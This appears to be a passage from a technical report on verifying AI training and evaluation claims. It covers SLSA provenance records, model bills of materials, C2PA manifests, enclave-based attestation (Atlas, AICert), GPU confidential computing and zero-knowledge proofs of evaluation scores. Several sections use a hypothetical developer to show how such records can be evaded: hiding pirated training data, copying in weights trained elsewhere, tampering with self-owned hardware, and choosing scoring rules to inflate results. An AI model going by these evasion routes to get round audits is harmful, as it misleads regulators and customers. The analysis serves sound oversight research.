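After checking the signature and digest, a verifier looks up the highest SLSA level it trusts the training platform to meet. Each verifier keeps its own list of these levels. In one SLSA example, a platform claims Level 3, but the verifier accepts it only up to Level 2.

Next, the verifier compares the source repository, the build type and the external parameters with the expected values, and rejects unfamiliar parameters. SLSA describes three ways to set these values. The verifier can accept the first version of a program and raise an alarm if later records differ, the producer can announce the values, or the source repository can contain them.

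All of these work well for a program whose next version comes from the same repository by the same steps. They suit training less well, because a new model usually has new data and settings, and only Osier knows what those should have been. A customer that compares Fernhill's record with Osier's announcement will catch an intruder or rogue employee who ran a different job, but not Osier itself. The record is more useful to a customer with its own rule, such as one that limits models to datasets on an approved list.

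Osier may not want its customers to see the settings. For such cases, SLSA defines a verification summary. Another party checks the full record against a written policy and signs the result. The summary lists the model, the verifier, the policy, the level reached and whether the model passed. Customers then have to trust the verifier, as SLSA warns. This could suit developers that treat their data mix as a trade secret, as long as customers can read the policy.

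### Linking pre-training, fine-tuning and quantisation

Few users run the checkpoint that comes out of the first long training run, known as pre-training. A developer usually trains it further on a smaller set of examples, which is fine-tuning, and may then store the weights with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory, which is quantisation. Each step changes the digest, so to preserve the history each record lists the previous step's output among its inputs:

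| Record | Input checkpoint | Other inputs | Output checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | Web text and code | 9f2c...41d7 |
| Fine-tuning | 9f2c...41d7 | 80,000 sample conversations | 61be...d093 |
| Quantisation | 61be...d093 | Quantisation program | b80a...57f4 |

A user who downloads the small version computes its digest, b80a...57f4, and uses it to find the quantisation record. That record lists 61be...d093 as its input, which leads to the fine-tuning record, and so on back to pre-training. If someone replaces the fine-tuned weights before quantisation, the input digest in the quantisation record no longer matches any output the user has a record for. A long run that crashes and resumes from a saved checkpoint can be recorded the same way, with the checkpoint as the output of one job and an input to the next.

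In-toto provides the common format for these statements, and SLSA specifies what a build record must contain. In a 2023 post for SLSA, the in-toto maintainers Aditya Sirish and Tom Hennen pointed out that in-toto also defines procedures for checking several kinds of attestation together. Different steps can have different signers, so a hospital could fine-tune Osier-1 on another company's platform and add that platform's record to Fernhill's.

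A level applies to only one step. If the hospital's platform reaches Level 3, the fine-tuned model has a Level 3 record even if nobody recorded the pre-training. The rule exists because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. Users therefore need to check each step separately. They also cannot tell whether a history starts at the true beginning or someone has left out earlier steps, so Osier could still hide its use of another developer's weights by giving Fernhill an altered copy as an ordinary input.

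### Bills of materials and a gate for models

Companies use a software bill of materials, which lists what went into a product, to look up known vulnerabilities and licence problems. A provenance record describes the process that made the product, and SLSA's dependency entries are too coarse for these lookups because they need not include a version, a licence or even the address a file came from.

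CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, have extensions for AI. The CycloneDX version is called an ML-BOM, and SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for models and datasets. They give developers standard places to describe the datasets, the model and the training process, so customers don't have to interpret a different home-made form from each developer. A bill of materials can be the predicate of a signed in-toto statement, and SLSA mentions SPDX as one option.

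A list of software components is easier to check than a list of training data, because a scanner can often recognise a known library inside a program. Nobody can recover a list of books from a weights file in the same way, so the customer depends much more on the honesty of whoever wrote the list.

Tan and colleagues propose using both kinds of document. They would put their training claims, most of which already appear in Fernhill's record, into in-toto predicates. They would store some claims, including the training settings, the seeds and the type of accelerator, only as digests, so a customer couldn't read these values until the developer revealed them.

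A separate set of release claims goes into a CycloneDX ML-BOM and tells the customer how to use the model safely:

- the model's name, version and digest, and optionally the signer's identity;
- the file format, with a ban on formats such as pickle that can run code when a program opens the file;
- whether the package contains custom code, converters or loaders;
- the results of scans for malware and unsafe files, with the versions of the scanning tools;
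- a summary of basic tests, with digests of the results;
- the permissions the model needs, such as access to the network, files or a GPU.

The customer's promotion gate reads these claims before the model enters the company's training, fine-tuning or deployment systems. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the package. It can also use reports from a trial run in an isolated environment. It then allows the model, quarantines it for human review, or blocks it, and logs the decision.

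In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub. The package has no signing identity, and its file format can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the package and lists what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the files to a safe format. If the company opens the package in an isolated environment and the package tries to contact an outside server, the gate can then block it.

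This position paper contains no results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models matters just as much.

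Tan and colleagues designed the gate against tampering, malicious uploads and forged records. They call a claim "verifiable" if a customer can confirm which model it belongs to. The gate could pass a model whose developer filled in every field falsely, and it may quarantine one whose developer honestly left a field blank. The company that runs the gate can make such quarantines less likely by accepting an explicit "unknown" for old models, but this also gives dishonest developers an easy answer.

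### A dishonest developer on a rented platform

SLSA has a separate category for producers that deliberately harm their customers. Its example is SpySheriff, a malicious program that posed as anti-spyware software. SLSA notes that openly published code makes such behaviour easier to discover, but adds, "For closed source software SLSA does not provide any solutions for malicious producers."

SLSA's older *Threats & mitigations* page and the latest version, 1.2, both state that an attack by the producer "cannot be directly mitigated through SLSA controls". Both advise customers to look for other reasons to trust a producer, such as an active community that reads the code or a reputation to protect. Version 1.2 adds protection against tampering with source code, and at its highest source level two people must review each change. This would stop a rogue engineer at Osier, acting alone, from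 altering the training code, but not two employees who had agreed to add the pirated books. SLSA lists collusion between trusted colleagues as a threat it does not address.

The rules for builds have the same limit. They protect against "unofficial" behaviour, meaning behaviour the producer did not intend, and are designed for attackers who cannot change the source repository. They do not cover Osier's use of the books, because Osier controls the repository and intended that use.

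Osier has several ways to train on the 400,000 pirated books using Fernhill's machines without the record identifying them as pirated. The simplest is to have the training program download them during the run. SLSA Level 3 permits network access, and the platform lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis, so the books may never appear in the list.

Osier could also mix the books into the web text before the run. Fernhill would compute a correct Merkle root over the mixture and sign it under the name "web-text". This is riskier for Osier because the root covers the books too. If a court later obtained the dataset, anyone could recompute the root and show that Fernhill had loaded these files.

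Another method is to train the model elsewhere and have the job at Fernhill copy in the finished weights. SLSA discusses copying when it explains why a tenant may report the output's digest. It lists the mitigation as "None; this is not a problem", because any build could have produced a given file by copying it from input to output. That is reasonable for software when the verifier trusts the source repository and only needs to reject builds from other sources. It is a serious gap when the claim is that this training run produced these weights from these data. Level 3 also allows a job to hand work to an outside machine, so Fernhill's record could describe a small program that fetched the weights from Osier's private cluster.

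Fernhill's signature still makes it harder for Osier to lie. With a handmade statement, Osier only had to leave out a line. Now it has to disguise what the job does, and the training code, whose digest is in the record, may contain evidence of that. If Fernhill includes dates, they help too, because a job that copies a file takes minutes, whereas the example run used 512 GPUs for 40 days, or about 490,000 GPU-hours. Osier could run the machines for 40 days for show, but that would be very expensive. Fernhill may also have bills and network logs that investigators could demand without asking Osier.

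### A laboratory that owns its cluster

If Osier owns the machines, its own staff run the control plane and hold the signing key. SLSA does not forbid this. A build platform can serve a single project, and SLSA includes an example of a small team that certifies its own platform. Osier could therefore have separate staff run the cluster, keep the key from its researchers, and claim Level 3.

This is valuable to Osier because a researcher or intern could no longer alter a run and forge its record. An outside customer gains much less. According to SLSA, Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the platform, and here the company whose honesty is in question owns the platform. A customer can respond by listing Osier's cluster at a lower level than Osier claims. Customers also can't save effort by examining a few shared platforms if every large laboratory has its own.

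Renting hardware does not guarantee separation either. If Osier rents bare machines and installs its own software to manage jobs, Fernhill supplies electricity and processors but sees little of the training. Similarly, when a software service lets customers bring their own build machines, SLSA's requirements apply to whichever systems supply the information in the record. Fernhill's protections are therefore irrelevant if Osier's machine generates the record.

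SLSA's *Current activities* lists draft rules for the build environment, under which the hardware would measure and report the machine's state before a build. This could reduce the need to trust the staff who run the machine. The draft may still change considerably.

### One provider signs the whole chain

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain, from the training data to each answer a user receives. The chain has five signed records, for the training corpus, the weights, an optional quantised version, the deployed model and the individual output. Each record after the first contains the digest of an earlier one, so a verifier can start with an answer and work back to the data.

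The corpus record holds a Merkle root, the number of documents, a field called `all_licensed`, the date of a licence audit and a count of suspicious documents. In the example, `all_licensed` is `true` and the count is zero. The format does not require an auditor's signature. Sharif's threats include false claims by a provider about the quality or licensing of its data, but the remedy amounts to having the provider sign the claim.

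The provider can run all four issuers named in the examples, for the data, the weights, the quantisation and the deployment, so their different names don't show that they are independent. The provider's long-lived root key authorises the keys that sign the weights and deployments. Sharif acknowledges that a thief with the root key could forge the entire chain, and the provider could do the same because it already holds that key.

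Outside evidence could enter in two places. The quantisation record gives the error that quantisation introduced in each layer, and anyone with both sets of weights can recompute it. The deployment record has a field for a hardware report from an NVIDIA processor. But Sharif's steps for checking the full chain cover only signatures and digests, not the hardware report.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The author marked it as intended for the standards track, which does not imply endorsement. Such drafts are valid for at most six months. This one is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a newer version.

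### Inclusion and completeness

Let $C$ be the set of documents in Osier's declared corpus and $T$ the set it really trained on. By publishing a record of its training data, Osier invites the reader to believe that $C = T$. This consists of two claims:

$$C \subseteq T \quad \text{and} \quad T \subseteq C.$$

The left-hand claim is that Osier used everything it declared, and the right-hand claim is that it used nothing else. An inclusion proof shows only that some document $m$ is in $C$. It provides no information about $T$, so it cannot support either claim.

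Sharif recommends inclusion proofs for audits and legal purposes because they reveal one document without the rest. A news agency could use them to confirm that Osier registered its articles, perhaps because Osier owes it a fee for each one. A publisher that suspects piracy instead needs proof that its work was not registered, because Osier has no reason to volunteer an inclusion proof that would incriminate it.

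Osier can also prove that a document is absent from $C$ if it sorts the documents' digests before building the tree. To show that a certain book is missing, it reveals two digests in neighbouring positions, one smaller than the book's digest and one larger. If the book were in the sorted list, its digest would be between them. The verifier also needs to know that the whole list is sorted, because otherwise Osier could have put the book's digest somewhere else. One solution is to publish all 15 million digests, which at 32 bytes each come to 480 megabytes. A publisher could then hash its own books and search the list.

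This proof works only for exact copies. If Osier removed the title page or split a book into chapters, the digests would not match. If Osier added random numbers before hashing to keep the documents secret, the publisher could not compute the digests. Even a perfect proof that a book is absent from $C$ does not rule out that the book is in $T$.

To establish that $T \subseteq C$, someone has to control or observe everything the training program reads. Software engineers call a build hermetic if it can use only inputs fixed in advance, which in practice means roughly that it has no network access. The current SLSA levels don't require hermetic builds or a complete record of dependencies, but SLSA lists both as possible requirements for a future Level 4. Cutting off network access would prevent Osier's program from downloading the books during the run. Osier could still hide them in the container,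 but at about half a megabyte of text per book they would take up some 200 gigabytes, and Fernhill would probably notice that this was unusually large for a package of software libraries.

SLSA is also drafting rules for dependencies, under which a platform would sign a separate record for each outside package it takes in. The strictest of the three draft levels would prevent anyone from bringing in a package by another route. A similar rule for datasets would come much closer to proving that nothing else was used. But the draft is meant to stop hostile packages such as the Shai Hulud worm, which spread through the npm software registry, and it lets the platform's operator and the verifier choose what to admit. Fernhill could enforce the rule against Osier, but if Osier used its own cluster, it would be responsible for its own compliance.

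## Atlas and AICert: trusted hardware signs each stage of training

A laboratory that owns its cluster also holds the key that signs its training records. An enclave could keep that key from the laboratory, because the processor signs instead of the staff. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this approach to a model's whole history, from data preparation to deployment. The three researchers, who work at Intel Labs, designed it for models that pass through several companies.

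### How Atlas records a stage

Suppose Osier fine-tunes Osier-1 on Fernhill's machines, and Fernhill has installed Atlas. The job runs in a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough for a whole operating system, which recent server processors from Intel and AMD can provide. A second program, called a sidecar, runs beside the training job and does the bookkeeping:

1. It checks the processor's report to make sure that the expected firmware and software have loaded.
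2. It hashes every file that enters the job and asks a verification service to check each file's history.
3. During the run it watches for new inputs and records changes to the weights and settings.
4. It hashes the resulting checkpoint and signs a record of the whole stage with a key generated in the enclave.

The verifier needs evidence that this key came from the enclave. Enclave designs usually provide it by putting the public key, or its digest, in the report that the processor signs. The processor also has to measure the sidecar's code, because an altered sidecar could record false digests.

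For Osier's fine-tuning, the record might contain the following, again with invented values:

```
Record 2: fine-tuning
    program measured:    4be0...77a2
    input checkpoint:    9f2c...41d7
    input conversations: 1f83...c90e
    output checkpoint:   61be...d093
    digest of record 1:  d52a...08f6
    signature by the enclave's key
```

The digest of record 1 makes this chain stricter than the SLSA chain, which a user follows through checkpoint digests. Several SLSA records could list the same checkpoint as their output, for instance one from the real pre-training run and one from a later job that copied the file, and Osier could show whichever looked better. An Atlas record identifies the exact earlier record it depends on, so Osier cannot replace that record later.

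The records go into a transparency log, which Spoczynski and colleagues built by extending Sigstore's log software. The log accepts a record only if its signature and hardware measurements pass a check. It also stores reference values, which are the expected digests of the model's files and the platform's software. A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the files with the reference values. It then checks the hardware reports to see whether the stage ran as expected, and follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

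Reference values can reveal that a Fernhill employee poisoned the data, because its digest will no longer match that of the data Osier sent. Like the expected values in SLSA, they don't reveal poisoning by Osier itself.

Spoczynski and colleagues count dishonest producers among the attackers. A producer might misstate what went into a model to get round regulation, or might collude with the cloud company. They say verifiers can detect undeclared inputs because Atlas captures every dependency and the log keeps a permanent record. However, they assume that the hardware works correctly and that whoever operates the log and its attestation service is honest. They also expect both model vendors and independent parties to operate these services. If Osier ran its own, the verifier would have to trust the company it wanted to check.

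### A record format made for photographs

Atlas stores its records in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which developed its standard in response to deepfakes. Its first users were photographers and news organisations. A C2PA manifest is a signed list of statements about a file. If an editor crops a photograph, the new picture's manifest lists the original as an "ingredient". The format suits models quite well because a fine-tuned model is similarly derived from a base model and a dataset. However, software support for models was poor, so Spoczynski and colleagues had to write about 2,300 lines of code to create and check the manifests.

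C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers both datasets and models. A typical dataset consists of text or binary files that have no place to embed a manifest, so the manifest goes in a separate file. If the dataset has many files, one top-level manifest can list the address and digest of each. A model's manifest can list the weights files and training data as ingredients, and it can include an attestation of the software and machine that produced the model. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on that modifies a base model and needs it to run. C2PA treats the adapter like any other fine-tuned model, with the base model and the fine-tuning data as its ingredients.

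Because the standard began in media, pictures in a training set may already have manifests from the camera or news agency that produced them. Someone other than Osier signed these manifests, so they are independent evidence of what the data are. Web text and scanned books seldom come with anything comparable.

C2PA recommends that developers record intermediate checkpoints, each with the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. But it accepts a manifest for the final model alone if the developer does not plan to release versions based on the intermediate ones. A verifier therefore can't treat a short history as a sign that Osier has hidden something.

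### Tests on two small models

The Atlas prototype works with Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning jobs, and uses TDX, Intel's enclave technology. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on BERT, a 2018 language model that engineers often fine-tune for particular tasks, and on a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by how well they match a query. They ran the reranker on Intel Xeon processors with two base models of roughly two billion parameters each, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Each training example consisted of a query, a matching text and a non-matching text.

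Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Caching earlier results and checking independent parts in parallel cut this time by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and plan more extensive ones. If the 8% applied to Osier's 40-day pre-training run on 512 GPUs, Atlas would add about three days, or 39,000 GPU-hours. But the figure comes from fine-tuning small models, which is weak evidence for a run of that size. The researchers also warn that continuous hardware attestation of every component would be expensive, and suggest full checks at critical stages with lighter ones in between. Their prototype protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but they leave fuller coverage of the GPU itself to newer hardware.

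Intel Labs has also released *Atlas CLI*, an open-source tool based on this work, which Intel recommends to organisations that outsource training or use other people's models. Version 0.3.0 comes with a warning that the code is unstable and unsuitable for production. Enclave support is optional at installation and works only on certain Google Cloud machines. Without it, the tool can still produce signed manifests, and a user can link a dataset to a model by typing a command. Such a manifest is the user's own claim, like the statement Osier wrote by hand. A verifier therefore can't rely on the format alone and must check that the manifest contains a hardware report.

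### AICert

AICert is an open-source fine-tuning tool from Mithril Security, a French startup. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, presented it in July 2024. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue that an outsider cannot check a training record by repeating the run, because this costs too much and the same code and data can produce different weights. They argue that the machine should therefore certify the run as it happens.

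AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM has registers that record what the machine loads. During a session, software cannot set these registers to a value of its choice. It can only combine the old value $r_{\text{old}}$ with a new measurement $m$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so a malicious program that loads later cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the machine measures its firmware and operating system as it starts. AICert then adds a digest of the training inputs, runs the fine-tuning and adds a digest of the outputs. The cloud company's TPM signs the register values, and the user receives them in a certificate. The user's software checks that the certificate came from a genuine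 TPM and that the machine loaded the expected system. The user can then inspect the input and output digests.

Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the project's code repository, describes running the fine-tuning program without an outside network connection, so that it can use only the model and dataset AICert fetched beforehand. This addresses the problem of undeclared data. The network rules are part of the measured operating system, so loosening them would change a register. This setup comes close to the hermetic build that SLSA has left for a possible future level.

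Mithril's further claim that developers can use AICert to prove they did not train a model on copyrighted data goes too far. The technical overview contradicts it, stating that AICert can certify only that specific code ran on some data, so somebody still has to examine the code and data. That was feasible in the proof of concept, which accepted only public datasets. In one example, the user fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a small public file of instructions.

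A TPM also protects less than an enclave does, because it records what the machine loaded but does not shield the machine's memory from its administrator. AICert uses a virtual TPM, which the cloud company, Microsoft Azure, provides as a service. The technical overview lists the cloud company as trusted, although Aguirre and Millet present the method as a way to avoid relying on a trusted third party. AICert is therefore closer to Fernhill's signed record than to Atlas, although its measurements and network rules are stricter than SLSA requires.

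AICert appears to be dormant. When a public index last copied its repository in May 2025, the code had not changed since 25 June 2024 and still came with a warning not to run it in production. AICert supported only fine-tuning, and Aguirre and Millet reported that no third party had audited it. In *Mithril Security Summer Update*, Millet promised a version within twelve months that would keep the training data confidential, and in *AICert v1.0*, Millet hoped to extend the tool to the full training process. According to the news site Sifted, Mithril's founder had already moved the company's resources to a framework for web agents in early 2024. Sifted's sources say that H Company, another French startup, bought Mithril later that year.

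### What the processor's signature covers

If the hardware works and the verifier can read the source code of Osier's training program, the enclave's signature establishes that this program ran on inputs with these digests and produced a checkpoint with this digest.

The verifier can read the measured program and see whether it trains a model, which closes the gap in SLSA that let a job copy in finished weights. The verifier must also be able to build the program from its source and get the same measurement, which is why Mithril designed its operating system image to be reproducible. If Osier keeps the program secret, the verifier has only a digest and cannot tell what the program does.

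For a single run, an enclave can provide evidence that the declared corpus is complete, which a Merkle root cannot. If the measured program hashes everything it reads, trains on all of it and has no network access, then the declared corpus $C$ and the real training set $T$ are the same for that run. But the verifier still doesn't know what is in $C$. Osier could mix the pirated books into its web text beforehand, as on Fernhill's platform. If Osier runs the mixing step in an enclave, Atlas can attest that step too, but somebody still has to vouch for the origin of the files at the start of the chain.

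The signature also doesn't cover runs outside the enclave. Osier could train one model in the enclave on licensed data and another elsewhere on the books, then show the first model's record to a regulator and serve the second through its API. Every statement in the record would be true, and customers would have no model file whose digest they could check against it. Osier could also train a separate model on the books and have it write some of the "web text" for the attested run. A verifier would need evidence about Osier's other chips to find such runs.

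Under these assumptions, and if the verifier rejects models with incomplete records, the five failures come out as follows:

| Failure | Does the hardware-signed record expose it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider swaps a file after signing | Yes, as an ordinary signature does |
| Osier leaves out a dataset | Yes, if the program loads it as a separate input. No, if Osier has mixed it into a declared dataset |
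| Osier tests one checkpoint and releases another | Yes, if the test also ran in an enclave that recorded the tested file's digest |
| Osier leaves out a bad evaluation result | No, because Osier can run the test outside the enclave |
| Osier leaves out an earlier training stage | Yes, if the verifier requires records all the way back to random starting weights |

The largest improvement on SLSA is in handling the last failure. If the program generates the starting weights itself, the run cannot secretly start from another developer's model. If the program loads them from a file, the record includes the file's digest, and the verifier can ask for the record of the run that produced the file.

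### GPU attestation in 2026

Most of the computation in training takes place on GPUs, which a CPU-only enclave does not cover. The tools for including GPUs have improved since the Atlas prototype. NVIDIA now supports enclaves that include the GPU, which it calls confidential computing, on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of chips. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key fused into it during manufacture. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's signed report together with measurements of the CPU enclave. Intel (2026) offers a similar combined check for its own enclaves and NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs.

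These reports cover the identity and configuration of the hardware and the integrity of its software. A program like Atlas's sidecar still has to hash the training data and weights. The check usually happens once, at startup, so the verifier also relies on the protections holding until the end of a run that may last several weeks.

Large training runs are harder to attest because they use many machines. On Hopper systems, NVIDIA can protect eight GPUs and the four switches between them as one unit. Osier's run on 512 H100 GPUs would need 64 such units, and the verifier would have to establish that all of them took part in the same run. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain. At a June 2026 conference, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a way to connect several machines, but they also listed open problems: implementations are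 inconsistent, standards for attestation policy have gaps, and engineers still need better ways to bind separate components so that an attacker cannot substitute one for another.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed with these protections. It measured this for inference, in which a finished model answers prompts, and throughput in its tests fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. Training could slow down by more or less than that. The security is also hard to check independently. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the GPU kernel module is the system's only open-source component, and the researchers had to speculate about parts they could not test.

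### When the developer owns the machines

Enclaves mainly protect a customer from the owner of a rented machine. With NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, for example, the customer doesn't have to trust the host's operating system or the software that manages its virtual machines. The customer wants this protection to work because a failure could expose its secrets. A training record is supposed to protect the public from the customer, so Osier, as the customer, might gain if the protection failed.

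Research published in 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can undermine enclave attestations. Intel (2025) and AMD (2025) say their protections do not cover such attacks. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Atlas's threat model.

This exclusion is tolerable if Osier rents from Fernhill. Osier's engineers cannot enter Fernhill's data centre to work on a server, so they would need help from Fernhill's staff, who would risk their jobs and their company's reputation. If Osier owns the machines, it has physical access and time, and no outsider is present to notice tampering. A record forged with a compromised machine could carry a valid hardware signature, and an outside verifier might be unable to detect the forgery.

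NVIDIA now offers an option called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which AI laboratories themselves operate and verify dedicated machines, and the infrastructure company stays outside the trusted boundary. This helps a laboratory protect its weights from theft, but it leaves an outside verifier without a cloud company that could contradict the laboratory's account.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) instead proposes a training platform that acts as a neutral third party and records the inputs, settings, software environment and outputs of every job as it runs, so the developer doesn't write its own record. Osier would have to move its training to such a platform, but a laboratory with its own cluster and secret methods has little reason to do that unless a customer or regulator insists.

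## Signed evaluation results: enclave audits and outside evaluators

Osier could hand over an evaluation much more easily than a training run, because testing a finished checkpoint may take hours rather than weeks. But the signed result has to be specific. Osier's handmade statement gave only one evaluation result, "71%" for school mathematics, without identifying the test.

### What the record has to specify

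A more useful record of the same result might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "osier-1", "digest": {"modelRoot": "58ea...b2f4"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:evaluation-record",
  "predicate": {
    "testSet": {"name": "school-mathematics", "version": "2.1",
                "questions": 500, "digest": "b4d8...0e16"},
    "prompts": "c05a...7f39",
    "tools": "none",
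    "sampling": {"temperature": "0.7", "maxTokens": 2048},
    "attemptsPerQuestion": 1,
    "scoringCode": "e913...4a6c",
    "rawOutputs": "17fb...d820",
    "result": "355 of 500 correct"
  }
}
```

The subject is the root digest of the whole model, so it covers the tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights. The prompt file holds the instructions and any worked examples the model receives with each question. The sampling settings control how random the model's word choices are. The scoring program determines which answers count as correct, and the raw outputs allow someone else to rescore the answers.

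Most of these choices can change the score. Suppose Osier-1 answers five questions three times each:

| Question | Correct answer | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If Osier counts only first attempts and its scoring program requires an exact character match, the model gets questions 1 and 2 right and scores 40%. If one correct attempt out of three is enough and the program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, the model fails only question 4 and scores 80%. Osier could honestly report either score, and both come from the same checkpoint and the same fifteen answers.

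Real scores vary in the same way. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. A compressed 4-bit version scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on three computer set-ups, and they attribute the differences to random sampling. Excluding answers that the scoring program couldn't read raises the 51.4% to 57.4%. The 16-bit version scored 58.9%, and they cite a published score of 66.7% for a prompt with five worked examples. A customer would learn very little from a signature on any of these percentages alone.

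Published results often lack such details. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathered 101,843 results on 635 benchmarks into a common format, found systematic gaps in what evaluators report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that nobody can replicate a study that omits the model version, the exact prompts or the parameter settings.

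### An enclave runs the test

A complete record can still contain a made-up score. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, dealt with this by having a processor sign the result. They used SGX, an early Intel enclave technology. A Python script in the enclave hashes the model $M$ and the test set $D$, runs the model on all $N$ examples, and computes the accuracy

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{1}[M(x)=y],$$

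which is the share of inputs $x$ for which the model gives the correct label $y$. The signed report then ties $h(M)$, $h(D)$ and $a$ together. It also identifies the script, and the verifier keeps a list of which claims each script may make. Developers can write further scripts for other properties, such as whether a model treats men and women differently.

Duddu and colleagues tested six small models, with 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters, on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. In the longest test, which took 109 minutes, they added 0.14 seconds. The baseline was the same test already running in an enclave, so these figures leave out the time that the enclave itself adds.

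Schnabl and colleagues measured that cost on a much larger model, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They also wanted to solve a problem of mutual distrust. An auditor doesn't want to show the developer its test questions, because the developer could train on them, and the developer doesn't want to give the auditor its weights. Their procedure keeps both secret:

1. The enclave starts and publishes an encryption key, together with a hardware report on its software. Both parties check the report.
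2. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the scoring program.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in an isolated area and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the result and the digests of the model, questions and program. The enclave publishes it in a transparency log.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61) divided by the cost of the GPU.

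The GPU enclaves described earlier have since made this objection much weaker. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), software and configuration changes remove most of the remaining slowdown.

A lack of memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to test the 4-bit version. Their enclave can compress a model and sign a statement linking the two versions. They suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model and present the compressed model's audit as a valid approximation. The statement shows only that the compressed model came from the full one. In their test, the two versions scored 7.5 percentage points apart on MMLU, although a difference in context length (how much text the model can take in) contributed to the gap.

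Publishing only one overall result protects the auditor's questions but prevents outsiders from inspecting the raw answers. If the scoring program could not read some of those answers, as happened here, the log would not show it.

The same design helps customers who use a model only through an API, where Guan's signed answers could not identify the weights. A second enclave loads the model, compares its digest with the one in the log, and signs each answer together with the audit result. The customer still has to trust the hardware maker, here Amazon, which also owns the machines.

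### A proof that the weights gave the score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation gave a certain result without seeing its secret inputs, and it needs no special hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues applied such proofs to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their software rewrites a model as a list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. The developer runs the test normally and saves the inputs and outputs, then computes a proof for each output that it came from the weights matching a published digest. The verifier checks the proofs and counts the correct answers. Alternatively, the developer can keep the individual answers private by adding a proof of the total.

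Generating one proof for nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219-gigabyte key file, but checking the proof took under three seconds. Each token requires its own proof, so a test with 500 one-token answers would take 16 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work.

Later systems handle much larger models, but each involves a compromise. *Sable* (2026) reproduces every rounding step of the calculation exactly but does not yet hide the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks only a sample of the model's layers, and its result for the largest model comes from a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a figure for an earlier system, zkLLM, which hides the weights but approximates some of the model's functions.

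| Source of the figure | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, for zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | about 0.02 seconds per token |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports speeds of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. At these speeds, a test with 500 questions at 1,000 tokens each would take about three hours to five days. A developer could accept that delay for an important test, but probably not for every test.

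Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, add a useful rule about the order of events. The auditor chooses the measure, and the developer publishes a commitment to its weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts $S$. The developer proves that the committed weights $\theta$ give the value

$$v = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S)),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is usually its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The auditor accepts if $v$ lies in a range fixed beforehand. The developer cannot tune the model to these texts, because it has already committed to the weights.

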